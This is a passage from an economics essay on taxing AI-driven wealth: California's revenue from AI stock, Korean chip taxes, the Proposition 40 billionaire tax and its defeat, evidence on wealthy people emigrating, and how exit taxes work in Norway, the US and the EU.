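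For a company of Anthropic's size, $1 billion is a modest sum. Facebook's 2012 offering brought California $1.3 billion on a valuation of $104 billion, according to The Next Web. At the same ratio, Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion would have produced about $12 billion. The comparison is rough, because the Anthropic figure covers only one month of withholding, and more tax will follow as employees sell shares and receive new ones. The Next Web had warned that offerings might raise less than Facebook's did relative to valuation, because companies now structure stock pay differently and employees have more ways to reduce their tax.

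The stock market's overall effect on California's budget is larger. AI share gains had raised state tax collections by about $11 billion by late 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Stock Gains Boost California Revenue by $11 Billion* (2025), though constitutional rules directed nearly all of it to schools and reserves. In May 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office raised its revenue forecast by $25 billion across the budget period, almost entirely because of AI. These sums overlap with the money from stock pay, so they should not be added together.

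The office doubts that the AI revenue will last. In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), it says the stock market appears to be in a speculative bubble. It forecasts a deficit of $2 billion for 2027-28 even with the AI revenue, and deficits of more than $30 billion a year if share prices crash. Reserves and borrowing would not cover deficits that large, so the state would almost certainly have to cut spending or raise taxes.

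Unlike their employees, founders usually get their shares when the company is worth almost nothing, so little of the value counts as pay. If shares that cost a founder $1,000 are now worth $10 billion, nearly all of that is a gain, and US income tax does not apply to it until the founder sells. A founder who needs cash can borrow against the shares, and a loan is not taxable income.

The tax is only postponed at first, but when an American owner dies, the heirs can treat the shares' market value on that date as their cost, so the income tax on the earlier gain disappears. Estate tax may still apply. Founders who give shares to charity, as several have pledged to do, also avoid income tax on the gain.

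### Countries that make the hardware

South Korea has had much more success with its ordinary corporate tax. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix already make large profits from chips, while many of their customers are still spending in the hope of future profits. The finance ministry expects the two companies' combined operating profit to rise from 91 trillion won in 2025 to 638 trillion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). The ministry forecasts 136.4 trillion won in corporate tax and a record 478.6 trillion won (about $353 billion) in total tax revenue, up from 373.9 trillion in 2025.

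Receipts are well on the way to those totals. Corporate tax brought in 36.2 trillion won in September, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's tax revenue surges 91.6 pct in September* (2026). 金融界's *韩国9月税收同比增26.4万亿韩元* (2026), a Chinese report on the same ministry data, puts corporate tax for January to September at 127.8 trillion won. Total tax revenue for those nine months was 385 trillion won, already more than in all of 2025.

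Korea's tax revenue from the chip boom arrived late because companies make an interim payment on first-half profits at the end of August, and part of it arrives in September. Corporate tax revenue for January to July was up by only 4.4 trillion won, to 51.8 trillion, according to *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026). Someone who checked the figures in July could have concluded that the government was getting almost nothing from the boom.

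Company figures can mislead in the same way. Samsung and SK hynix paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). That is less than 5 percent of their operating profit in that period, but most of the payment would have been tax on their 2025 profits, which were far lower.

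The ministry also expects Korean personal income tax revenue to rise by 16.9 percent in 2026, partly because of bonuses at chip companies and a special dividend from Samsung. Heavy share trading in the first half of the year has increased revenue from the tax on securities transactions.

*Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (Park, 2026) reports that the ministry forecasts 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax for 2027, more than the 180 trillion it expects from income tax. This makes the budget depend heavily on two companies in an industry known for sharp downturns. The forecast has revived calls for a Future Fund to smooth tax revenue. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) reports that the government wants a new way to share both the tax revenue and the chip makers' excess profits, and that business and labour disagree about how far it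 should reach into company earnings.

In Taiwan, where many of the most advanced AI chips are made, President Lai Ching-te proposed paying everyone NT$10,000 (about $313) and credited strong growth in AI-related industries, according to Focus Taiwan's *Universal NT$10,000 cash handout to be included in 2027 budget* (2026). The payments would cost NT$235.7 billion (about $7.4 billion). The main opposition party wants to pay twice as much out of surplus tax revenue, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT proposes NT$20,000 universal cash handout* (2026).

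Nobody has received either payment. The government hopes to start paying in January 2027 if the legislature passes the budget by January 5, according to Focus Taiwan's *Premier looks to issue NT$10,000 cash handout by Lunar New Year* (2026). A one-time payment is at least easier to stop than a permanent programme if chip profits fall.

### What AI growth would do to US debt

Over the longer run, AI could help public finances mainly by making the economy grow faster. CBO expects US federal debt to rise from 101 percent of national output (GDP) in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models four scenarios in which AI raises growth further. Gordon and Patel's summary for the Tax Policy Center, *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, reports that AI lowers debt in 2056 by 39 to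 49 percentage points of GDP. Debt still reaches about 126 percent in the best case.

Very little of the improvement comes from extra tax. In the first scenario, annual productivity growth is half a percentage point higher and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt ends up 39 points lower. Government spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30 of those points, and higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2. For example, pensions for people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages, so they shrink relative to a fast-growing economy.

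Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this for thirty years. Over long periods, Congress has kept most spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable as a share of GDP. If that continues, part of the improvement will vanish. Helping displaced workers would also cost money. Axios reports a Yale Budget Lab projection in which AI growth lowers federal debt in 2035 from 118 to 108 percent of GDP, but only to 112 percent if the government supports those workers more generously.

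Debt falls most in the scenario where AI destroys many jobs and all the additional income goes to wealthy owners of capital. But that scenario also assumes twice as large a boost to productivity growth as the other three, so its larger fall in debt doesn't show that such a shift is good for the budget. Even with the larger boost, debt falls by only about 10 points more than in the first scenario. Gordon and Patel attribute the small difference to the light taxation of capital income, and report that debt would fall below its current share of GDP if the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates. They think this would do more for the budget than a special tax on AI. But Dynan and colleagues leave international financial flows out of their analysis, so the result depends on owners and their capital remaining taxable in the US.

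## Do rich owners leave when their wealth is taxed?

Some rich people move to avoid wealth taxes, but most studies find that they are a small minority of those who owe the tax. A state can still lose a lot of revenue, because AI fortunes are so concentrated that a few departures can remove a large part of the tax base. Owners can also stay and declare less wealth, in which case the state loses some wealth tax but still collects their income tax.

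### What happened after earlier tax changes

Some of the best evidence on moves between countries comes from Scandinavia. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven, Kolsrud and colleagues, 2024) uses tax records from Sweden and Denmark, which have both abolished their wealth taxes. It estimates that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. Because so few people left, the effect on the national economy was small.

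Estimates from Switzerland look far larger. Each canton sets its own wealth tax rate. Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022) found in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* that people declare 43 percent less wealth where the rate is one percentage point higher. Only about a quarter of that gap comes from people moving. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) calculate in *California Billionaires* that emigration therefore removes around 10 percent of the tax base per percentage point. House prices, which rise when taxes fall, explain another part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably under-declaration, since Swiss banks do not report their clients' balances to the tax office.

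People can change their official residence without actually moving. When every Spanish region except Madrid introduced a wealth tax, the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid rose by 7.5 percent relative to the other regions. Boll and colleagues say this implies a loss of 8 to 10 percent of the tax base for each percentage point of tax. But they add that some Spaniards use second homes to claim residence where they do not live, and that the tax authorities do little to stop them.

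American billionaires have responded strongly to state estate taxes. Until 2001, a federal credit offset these taxes, so a billionaire's heirs owed the same amount wherever the billionaire had lived. Moretti and Wilson (2023), in *Taxing Billionaires*, found that after Congress phased out the credit, the number of people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans fell by 35 percent in states with an estate tax, relative to states without one. Older billionaires were more likely to move, as one would expect with a tax due at death. The average estate tax rate was 8.25 percent. Scaling the result down to a one-time 5 percent wealth tax, Boll and colleagues suggest that such a tax, if announced well in advance, could shrink a state's tax base by 21 percent.

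Few high-income Californians left in response when the state raised its top income tax rates by up to 3 percentage points in 2012. Rauh and Shyu (2024) found in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners* that an extra 0.8 percent of taxpayers in the top bracket left the following year. The state still lost about 45 percent of the revenue it would otherwise have gained in the first year, mostly because people who stayed reported less income.

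Evidence from Norway and Britain is harder to interpret. After Norway raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1 percent in 2022, the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* counted more than 30 very rich people who left that year, more than in the previous 13 years combined. But Norway raised its tax on dividends at the same time, and the count does not show how much tax revenue Norway lost when they left. In April 2025, Britain ended non-domicile status, which had let residents with a permanent home abroad avoid British tax on foreign income they kept offshore. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, assumed that 12 percent of these residents without trusts and 25 percent of those with trusts would leave. Tax returns for the first year under the new rules are not due until January 31, 2027, and early counts rely on partial sources such as payroll records and the addresses of company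 directors.

Boll and colleagues use the Swiss result to estimate how high California could set an annual wealth tax. If each percentage point of tax drives out 10 percent of the base, revenue peaks at a rate of about 10 percent a year. The peak falls to 3.8 percent once they account for the tax shrinking the fortunes of those who stay. They expect a 1 percent tax to raise 88 percent of what it would raise if nobody moved. The 10 percent figure is hard to believe, because Swiss wealth taxes are mostly below 1 percent and nobody has seen how people respond to a rate ten times as high. The estimate for a 1 percent tax is much more credible.

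### California's Proposition 40

Proposition 40, which a health care workers' union filed in October 2025, would have imposed a one-time tax on billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026. The rate would have phased in above $1 billion of worldwide wealth, reaching 5 percent of the whole fortune at $1.1 billion. The state would have measured that wealth on December 31, 2026, excluding directly owned real estate and most pensions. Owners could have spread the payments over five years at extra cost. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care, to make up for federal cuts.

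Billionaires had little time to leave the state, because the union published the final text on November 26, 2025, five weeks before the residence date. Buying a house in another state is not enough to end tax residence in California, which depends on where a person's work, family and business ties are.

Even so, the reported departures were large when measured by wealth. Lin (2026), in *Billionaires fleeing California*, reports that seven billionaires who publicly moved away held about $540 billion. They made up less than 3 percent of the state's roughly 250 billionaires. Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, calculate that publicly confirmed departures removed 28.6 percent of the tax base.

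Probably not all of these people would have escaped the tax. Boll and colleagues reviewed a Forbes list of seven possible leavers and think Google co-founder Larry Page and three less wealthy billionaires may have left in time. Sergey Brin reportedly splits his time between Nevada and California but still works at Alphabet in Silicon Valley, so he probably remained a California resident. Mark Zuckerberg bought property in Florida but still runs Meta from California.

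The departures look even smaller when measured by income tax. Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang hold about 40 percent of the wealth of California's billionaires, but Boll and colleagues estimate they pay only 9 percent of the group's state income tax. Between 2019 and 2025, Page paid an average of $76 million a year on his Alphabet wealth, and Brin $52 million. In three of those years they paid nothing, because they sold no shares and received no dividends.

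### $100 billion or $30 billion?

The supporters' estimate starts from Forbes's July 2026 figure of $2.3 trillion for the wealth of California's billionaires. Five percent of that is $115 billion, and Boll and colleagues subtract 10 percent for avoidance of every kind to get $104 billion. Saez also gave the campaign unpaid advice on the design of the tax. Cal State Fullerton's comparison of the rival estimates lists three reasons for assuming so little avoidance: the state had already fixed the residence date, most of the wealth was in listed shares, and there were few enough billionaires to audit each one.

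Joshua Rauh and his co-authors at Stanford's Hoover Institution first estimated much lower revenue, about $40 billion, using a method explained in *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*. Excluding homes and people who had left years earlier, such as Oracle's Larry Ellison, reduced revenue to $94.2 billion. Accounting for announced departures reduced it to $67.5 billion. They made the final reduction because evidence from European wealth taxes suggested that the full response would be nearly twice as large as the announced one. By October, Jaros and Rauh had lowered the estimate to about $30 billion.

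| Estimate | Wealth tax raised | Income tax lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Boll and colleagues, main estimate | $104bn | $0.15bn |
| Boll and colleagues, if four billionaires escape and three more leave later | $89bn | $0.51bn |
| State's Legislative Analyst | Tens of billions | Less than $1bn |
| Jaros and Rauh | $30bn (range $28bn–$36bn) | $1bn–$3.5bn |

The nonpartisan analyst's figures come from the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40*, part of the official ballot material. The office had earlier expected an annual loss of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A study by Jared Walczak, publicised by the taxpayers' group CalTax in *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion*, put the annual loss higher than any estimate in the table.

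Announced departures explain less than half of the gap between $100 billion and $30 billion. Jaros and Rauh start from a tax base of about $1.9 trillion, and after the departures, a 5 percent tax on the rest would still raise almost $69 billion. The further drop to $30 billion comes from the chance that courts would strike the tax down and from doubts about which assets the state could include, which may be good reasons to expect less revenue but are not evidence that rich people leave.

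Both sides also use the same Swiss estimate of how many people move, but disagree about what it implies for a one-time tax. At 3 percent interest, paying 5 percent once costs about as much as paying 0.15 percent every year forever. If each percentage point of annual tax drives out 10 percent of the base, the one-time tax would drive out only 1.5 percent of the wealth. At the same rate, half the wealth would leave if billionaires expected to pay 5 percent every year. The estate tax study suggests that 21 percent of the wealth would leave.

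Boll and colleagues argued that a tax that never returned would not keep people away permanently. Rauh's team replied that temporary taxes in California tend to last. The first estimate used the example of the 2012 income tax increase, which voters had already extended once. The proposal would also have permanently removed a constitutional limit of 0.4 percent on taxes on financial assets and similar property, which would have made another wealth tax easier. The billionaires had some reason to worry, since Californians made the higher income tax rates permanent in November 2026, on the same ballot as Proposition 40.

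### How many can leave before the state loses money?

Suppose the billionaires in a state own $100 billion, and the state charges a one-time 5 percent levy on that wealth. People who leave in time escape the levy. If those who leave own a share x of the wealth, the levy raises 5(1 − x) billion dollars.

The state also loses income tax from those who leave. Suppose they would have realised 2 percent of their wealth as taxable income each year and paid California's top rate of 13.3 percent on it. If all $100 billion left, the state would lose $266 million a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, losing this amount every year forever is the same as losing 0.266/0.03 = $8.87 billion today. The state therefore breaks even when

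5(1 − x) = 8.87x,

which gives x = 5/13.87, or about 36 percent. If less of the wealth leaves, the state comes out ahead.

The table shows the share of wealth that can leave before the state loses money. That share depends heavily on how much income the people who leave would have reported and how long the state goes without their tax.

| Taxable income as a share of wealth | Lost forever, 3% discount rate | Lost forever, 1.5% discount rate | Lost for five years, 3% discount rate |
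|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 75% | 60% | 96% |
| 1% | 53% | 36% | 89% |
| 1.5% | 43% | 27% | 85% |
| 2% | 36% | 22% | 80% |
| 2.25% | 33% | 20% | 78% |
| 4% | 22% | 12% | 67% |

Several of these rows match positions in the dispute. Walczak assumed that billionaires' taxable income is 2.25 percent of their wealth. Boll and colleagues found from company filings that the figure was only 0.38 percent for the listed shares of Page, Brin and Zuckerberg in 2025. They estimate that California billionaires as a whole pay 0.2 percent of their wealth in income tax each year, which corresponds to taxable income of about 1.5 percent of wealth. The 2 percent in the example is close to the average for 2019 to 2025.

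If 28.6 percent of the wealth leaves, as Jaros and Rauh estimate, the state in the example still gains about $1 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent. It loses $1.5 billion at 1.5 percent, the rate Boll and colleagues say Rauh's team used in its first estimate. A lower discount rate can be reasonable if the lost tax payments would have grown over time. Halving the discount rate doubles the loss, and a fifty-fifty chance that courts strike down the levy halves the expected gain, so both have the same effect on the break-even share.

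Jaros and Rauh conclude that Proposition 40 would have left California $38.9 billion worse off in today's money, and 85 percent of their 100,000 simulations show a loss. Since they expect the tax to raise about $30 billion, they must put the lost income tax at nearly $70 billion. At a 3 percent discount rate, that equals losing about $2.1 billion every year forever. Lin reports that, by Boll and colleagues' latest estimate, all California billionaires together paid $4.3 billion in income tax in 2025. A loss of about half that amount seems too pessimistic, because the richest people on the list of leavers pay so little income tax.

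The example also slightly understates the levy's benefit to the state, because it assumes that everyone who leaves escapes the levy, but Proposition 40 would still have taxed people who left after the residence date. If everyone who left had still owed the levy, the state in the example would have gained as long as less than 56 percent of the wealth left afterwards. Some of the people in these estimates had already left by November, and rejecting the tax could recover their income tax only if they came back. A calculation that counts their departure as a cost is therefore more useful for judging whether the union should have proposed the tax than for deciding how Californians should have voted.

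### Billionaires fought the tax instead

*California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026) reports that Californians rejected the measure by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. That spending was small compared with the tax billionaires could have owed. Page and Brin alone could have owed more than $25 billion, because they hold almost a quarter of the wealth the tax would have covered.

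*California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* (Croucher, 2026) argues that the states with the most billionaires have the most to gain from taxing them but also face the best-funded opposition. The opposition's funding was probably not the only reason Proposition 40 failed. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the tax from early on, and in June the union offered to cut the rate to 2 percent but could not reach a deal with his office.

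Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which tech billionaires had put on the ballot to block the tax. It led by 2.6 percentage points with an estimated 96 percent of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires gave $159 million to that campaign. The $378 million may include some of this money, since one committee campaigned on both measures.

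Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on personal property. The California Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary* lists business interests, intellectual property and financial assets, so the ban would presumably cover rights to AI models as well as shares in AI companies. The ban does not cover real estate or affect existing income taxes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that only another ballot measure can repeal it.

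The amendment also bans taxes based on what a person did or where they lived before the tax took effect, except in a declared emergency. This rules out the early residence date that made Proposition 40 hard to avoid by moving. The union plans to try again in 2028, but unless its next measure also repeals this rule, billionaires will have time to move before the tax takes effect.

The result does not show that voters oppose taxing the rich. ABC News reports that Washington voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved higher rates for high earners. But neither tax applies to the gain on shares that a founder never sells.

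### Are AI founders like earlier millionaires?

AI founders should find it harder than most rich people to hide their wealth. About 65 percent of the wealth of California's billionaires was in large holdings of listed shares at the end of 2025, according to Boll and colleagues, and companies must report those holdings publicly. The large under-declaration found in Switzerland is therefore probably a poor guide to how AI founders would respond to a wealth tax. Private companies are harder to value, but funding rounds give the tax office a recent price. Proposition 40 would have used any equity funding from the previous two years to value them.

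Founders who still run their companies have more reason to stay than retired billionaires do. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang work in Silicon Valley, while Larry Page no longer runs Google and reportedly spends most of his time in Florida. The people who run OpenAI and Anthropic now have a similar reason to stay, but some of them may have stepped down in ten years and be freer to move.

The low income tax that Page and Brin have paid may be a poor guide to what newer founders would pay. Suppose a founder leaves with $10 billion of shares that cost almost nothing, and would otherwise have sold a tenth of them each year for ten years. California would lose $133 million a year in income tax, worth about $1.13 billion today at a 3 percent discount rate. That is more than twice the $500 million that a 5 percent levy would have raised from the same founder. If everyone who left were like this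 founder, the state would lose money overall once about 31 percent of the wealth had left. If they had planned to keep their shares or give them to charity, many more could leave before the state lost money.

A founder's departure does not reduce California's corporate tax, which depends on a company's sales in the state. The threat of Proposition 40 also did not stop investors from funding Californian companies. Boll and colleagues report that Californian start-ups received 82 percent of US equity investment in start-ups in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 48 percent between 2006 and 2024. But a few very large investments, mainly in Anthropic and OpenAI, account for the increase, so the figures are weak evidence of where the next founder will start a company.

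### Moving to another state or another country

Moving from California to Nevada is much easier than moving abroad. Founders keep their citizenship, can fly back to the office in about an hour, and escape California's income tax. Rauh's team argued in its first estimate that European evidence understates how many people would leave California because it reflects the difficulty of moving between countries. But Boll and colleagues say the team relied on a Swiss study, which measures moves between cantons. Those moves can be even easier than moves between American states.

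The evidence suggests that national borders limit how many rich owners leave in response to a wealth tax. One percentage point of wealth tax reduced the tax base by about 10 percent through moves within Switzerland, but reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 percent in the Scandinavian study. These figures are not fully comparable because the first is a share of wealth and the second is a share of people. If the richest are the most likely to leave, as happened in California, the Scandinavian loss of wealth could be considerably larger than 2 percent.

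The United States could tax its billionaires more easily than California can, because it taxes its citizens wherever they live. An American founder who moved to Monaco would still owe any federal wealth tax, and giving up citizenship can trigger a tax on unrealised gains. Most other countries tax people mainly while they live there, so founders in France or Britain can escape a future wealth tax by moving abroad. An agreement between governments to tax billionaires would leave them fewer places to go. A government could copy California's early residence date to catch owners by surprise once, but to collect every year, it would need a way to tax those who leave.

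## Can a state charge people and companies for leaving, or stop them?

An exit tax applies to people's unrealised gains when they leave a state's tax jurisdiction. It can work well on a founder who is already rich, because most of the gain arose before departure, but it works badly on one who leaves while the company is still small. Some governments block departures or sales altogether, as China did in 2026 with the AI company Manus. This gives the state control over technology but does not necessarily bring in any money.

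### How an exit tax works

Suppose a founder leaves Norway with $10 billion of shares that cost almost nothing. When the founder's tax residence ends, Norway taxes the shares as if the founder had sold them at market value just before leaving. The gain is the market value minus what the shares cost, or about $10 billion. Norway taxes share income at 37.84 percent, according to the Norwegian government's *Response to the request for information concerning Norwegian exit tax rules*, so the bill is about $3.78 billion.

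The founder hasn't sold anything and may not have the cash to pay. PwC lists three ways to pay: at once, in interest-free instalments over 12 years, or in full after 12 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $3.78 billion due in 12 years is worth $2.11 billion today. A founder who waits the 12 years and takes no dividends gives up about 21 percent of the fortune in today's money instead of 38 percent.

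The table applies four countries' rules to the same founder and the same discount rate.

| Country | Who owes the tax | Tax on $10bn gain | Latest payment | Value of that payment today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | People who give up citizenship, or a green card held in 8 of the last 15 years, and have at least $2m or a high income tax bill | $2.38bn (23.8%) | On sale, with interest | About $2.4bn |
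| Norway | Residents with gains above NOK 3m (about $300,000) | $3.78bn (37.84%) | After 12 years, no interest | $2.1bn |
| Germany | Owners of at least 1% of a company, resident for 7 of the last 12 years | $2.85bn (28.5%) | Seven yearly instalments, no interest | $2.5bn |
| France (2019 rules) | Owners of shares worth over €800,000 or of half a company, resident for 6 of the last 10 years | About $3.5bn (35%) | Cancelled after five years if the owner keeps the shares | Nothing |

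Norway has the highest rate, but its bill is worth less than the American or German one if the founder pays as late as possible. France also has a high rate, but a founder who waits long enough pays nothing. The required wait used to be 15 years.

### Why American founders are harder to lose

The US exit tax, in section 877A of the tax code, applies when people give up citizenship, not when they move. Until then, citizens abroad owe US tax, with a credit for foreign tax. An American founder who moves to Singapore, which does not generally tax capital gains, still owes the US government 23.8 percent of the gain when selling shares.

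Giving up citizenship can cost more than keeping it. A founder who remains a citizen and holds the shares until death pays no income tax on the gain, while one who gives up citizenship owes $2.38 billion immediately, or later with interest. Americans who then receive gifts or inheritances from that person may also owe a 40 percent tax on them.

*Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares the cost of moving with the wealth tax that an owner would avoid. US rules add continuing tax obligations and the exit tax to the cost. The comparison also shows the limits of an exit tax like Norway's. If wealth grows by 3 percent a year before tax, a 1.1 percent annual wealth tax paid forever has a present value of

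0.011 / (0.05 − 0.03 + 0.011) = 35 percent of the fortune,

again at a discount rate of 5 percent. Someone who leaves Norway avoids this wealth tax whether or not there is an exit tax. The exit tax mainly takes away a second reward for leaving, which is escaping tax on past gains. A founder who stayed would probably have owed that tax sooner or later.

A US state has much weaker tools. A Californian who moves to Nevada can then sell $10 billion of shares and owe California nothing on the gain. Had the person stayed, California would have collected $1.33 billion at its top rate. California can still tax pay that people earned in the state, including shares they received for working there, but generally only the state where the owner lives can tax the gain on a founder's shares.

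States cannot tax people by citizenship, because Americans become citizens of a new state by moving there. The US Constitution protects the right to move between states and limits what a state can tax outside its borders. Congress has also barred states from taxing former residents' pensions. No state has a general exit tax on unrealised gains, and courts might strike one down if it burdened people who leave more heavily than those who stay.

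### Do exit taxes keep people at home?

There is little direct evidence on how exit taxes affect whether people and companies leave. Norway has changed its exit tax several times, but it also raised other taxes in 2022, which makes the exit tax's effect hard to isolate.

Norway's 2007 exit tax had a large gap. An owner could postpone payment until selling the shares, and the liability lapsed after five years if the owner had kept them. Norway closed this gap in late November 2022, and BDO's *Norway national budget 2025 makes amendments to exit tax rules* separates departures before then from those under the later rules. Most of the rich people who left in 2022 could therefore expect to sell tax-free after a five-year wait. Their departures show what happens under a weak exit tax, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a strong one.

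*Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) used population and tax records to measure those departures. The share of households with more than NOK 100 million that left rose from 0.2 percent a year to more than 2 percent in 2022. The share did not change significantly among households with NOK 15 million to 25 million, whose average wealth tax rate barely moved. Those who left had paid about 2.3 percent of all wealth tax in 2021. Companies whose owners left had 12.6 percent less revenue than companies whose owners stayed, so a departure can harm the economy as well as the budget.

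Blandhol estimated the effects of an exit tax using a model of business owners who choose where to live and where to run their companies. The model's exit tax is 1 percent of a company's market value, or $100 million for the founder with $10 billion, while Norway's actual tax on that founder is nearly 38 times as large.

| Change from the economy before the 2022 reform | Wealth tax revenue | Output |
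|---|---|---|
| Higher wealth tax only | −88% | −1.3% |
| 1% exit tax only | +29% | +4.2% |
| Both | −85% | +0.2% |

The exit tax keeps more of the most productive owners at home, so output recovers. But it hardly raises wealth tax revenue once the higher wealth tax is in place.

The 88 percent loss is hard to believe. If fortunes paying 2.3 percent of the tax left every year and no new ones replaced them, it would take about 90 years to lose that much revenue. The model also assumes that the response in the year of the reform shows how owners will behave permanently, although some may have left in 2022 instead of a few years later. Its more modest prediction, that charging people to leave reduces departures, is plausible but has not yet been tested against Norway's actual tax.

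Announcing an exit tax in advance could bring departures forward. If a government says in March that a 38 percent charge will begin in January, an owner thinking of leaving has nine months to do so. Norway avoided this in 2024 by applying most of its new rules from March 20, the day it proposed them. A later rule on dividends applied from October 7, the day the government presented its budget, according to the Norwegian government's *The National Budget 2025*.

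But a government can't stop people from guessing that a stricter tax is coming. BNN Bloomberg's *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025) concludes that a broad wealth tax can be worth having despite the departures, but this conclusion doesn't show how much the exit tax contributed.

### Where exit taxes run into trouble

A private company's value is partly a matter of opinion. If the US tax office values a founder's stake at $10 billion and the founder's adviser values it at $6 billion, the difference in tax is $952 million. Even the price from a recent funding round can overstate the value of the founder's stake, because investors often get rights that founders' shares lack.

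Book value, the figure in the company's accounts, is worse. Norway's wealth tax uses it for unlisted companies, and Blandhol cites an estimate that this valued their shares at about 70 percent of market value on average in 2021. The gap is probably far larger for an AI developer, whose accounts may record almost no value for a model it built itself.

Founders may also lack the cash to pay an exit tax. In Sifted's *Leaving Norway is taxing*, the founder Alex Svanevik gives the example of someone who owns 30 percent of a start-up valued at $10 million. Moving abroad to expand the business would trigger about $1 million of tax on $3 million of shares that the founder may be unable to sell. Norway solves much of this problem by giving founders twelve years of interest-free credit, and it accepts the shares as security. But if the company fails, the founder may still owe the tax.

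Falling share prices are a serious risk in an AI boom. The founder in the example still owes Norway $3.78 billion if the shares later lose value, and a fall of more than 62 percent would leave them worth less than the tax. Norway's older rules reduced the bill when shares fell after departure. Wikborg Rein's *The Tax Commission's report* (2026) explains that in June 2026 a Norwegian tax commission suggested considering a deduction for losses that owners realise within three years of leaving.

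The commission also wants to change how Norway collects exit tax from dividends. People who have postponed payment must put 70 percent of any dividend towards the tax. On a dividend of $100 million, that leaves $30 million. If Norway also withholds 25 percent, its ordinary rate for foreign shareholders, $5 million remains before any tax in the new country. The commission would lower the share to 37.84 percent and deduct the withholding tax.

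Norway had a good reason for the rule, because owners could previously move away, take the company's value out as dividends, then return and sell the emptied company for little. To close such loopholes, a government has to collect the tax before the owner sells, when the owner is short of cash.

European law limits how governments can tax people and companies that leave. In the 2011 National Grid Indus case, the European Court of Justice ruled that the Netherlands could calculate tax on a departing company's gains but could not insist on immediate payment. The ruling led Norway to propose changes to its own exit tax rules, according to International Tax Review's *National Grid Indus case spurs new exit tax rules for Norway*. In a 2006 case about an individual, the court had said that the country the person left must take account of any fall in asset prices after the move if the new country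 does not.

Norway is outside the European Union but has to follow much of its single-market law. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that it does, opened an inquiry into Norway's rules with its *Request for Information concerning Norwegian exit tax rules for natural persons* (2025). A rule that taxes founders at boom prices and ignores later losses looks vulnerable under that law.

The most important weakness, though, is that founders can leave before they succeed. If a founder's stake is worth $10 million, the Norwegian exit tax is at most $3.8 million, and Norway gets nothing from the growth if the stake later reaches $10 billion abroad. Founders who expect the most growth therefore have the strongest reason to leave early. Facebook co-founder Eduardo Saverin gave up US citizenship in 2011, the year before the company went public, so his exit tax depended on its value before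 the offering. US income tax doesn't apply to the rise in his shares since then.

An exit tax can also deter people from moving to a country. The Norwegian commission recommended exempting temporary residents for this reason, and Germany, France and the United States already require several years of residence before their exit taxes apply. But an exemption that attracts foreign founders also lets them leave without paying exit tax on their gains. A researcher who comes to California on a temporary visa, starts an AI company and moves away before getting a green card owes no US exit tax, however rich the company has made them.

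None of this is a reason to reject an exit tax. NHH's *We need an exit tax! How to design it?* reports that a panel of Nordic experts agreed unanimously that there should be one. For a medium-sized country, I expect an exit tax to work best if it gives owners years to pay, takes shares as security and lowers the bill if prices collapse. Even then, it would collect mainly from founders who became rich before leaving.

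### When a company leaves

The European Union requires its members to charge companies an exit tax under Article 5 of the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive. The tax applies when a company moves its tax residence abroad, or when it moves assets to a foreign branch and the home country loses the right to tax them. The taxable gain is the assets' market value minus their value for tax purposes.

Suppose an AI developer moves patents and model rights worth €1 billion to a branch in another country. It has already deducted all its development costs, so the assets' tax value is zero and the whole €1 billion is gain. At a tax rate of 25 percent, it owes €250 million. If the assets stay within the EU, it can pay €50 million a year for five years. The new country generally has to accept €1 billion as the starting value, so it does not tax the same gain again.

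Copying model weights to a foreign server would not normally trigger this tax, because the home country can still tax the income from the model. If the company sells the model rights to a separate subsidiary, transfer pricing rules apply instead.

The United States decides a company's tax residence by where it is incorporated. An American developer that moves its headquarters and engineers to Dublin remains an American taxpayer. To escape, it has to become the subsidiary of a foreign parent, usually through a merger.

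Section 7874 of the tax code makes this difficult. If the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new parent, the United States treats the parent as an American company too. If they own between 60 and 80 percent, the parent counts as foreign, but the American company loses some tax reliefs for ten years. These rules don't apply to groups that already have at least a quarter of their staff, assets and income in the parent's country. The shareholders may also owe tax on their gains when they exchange their shares.

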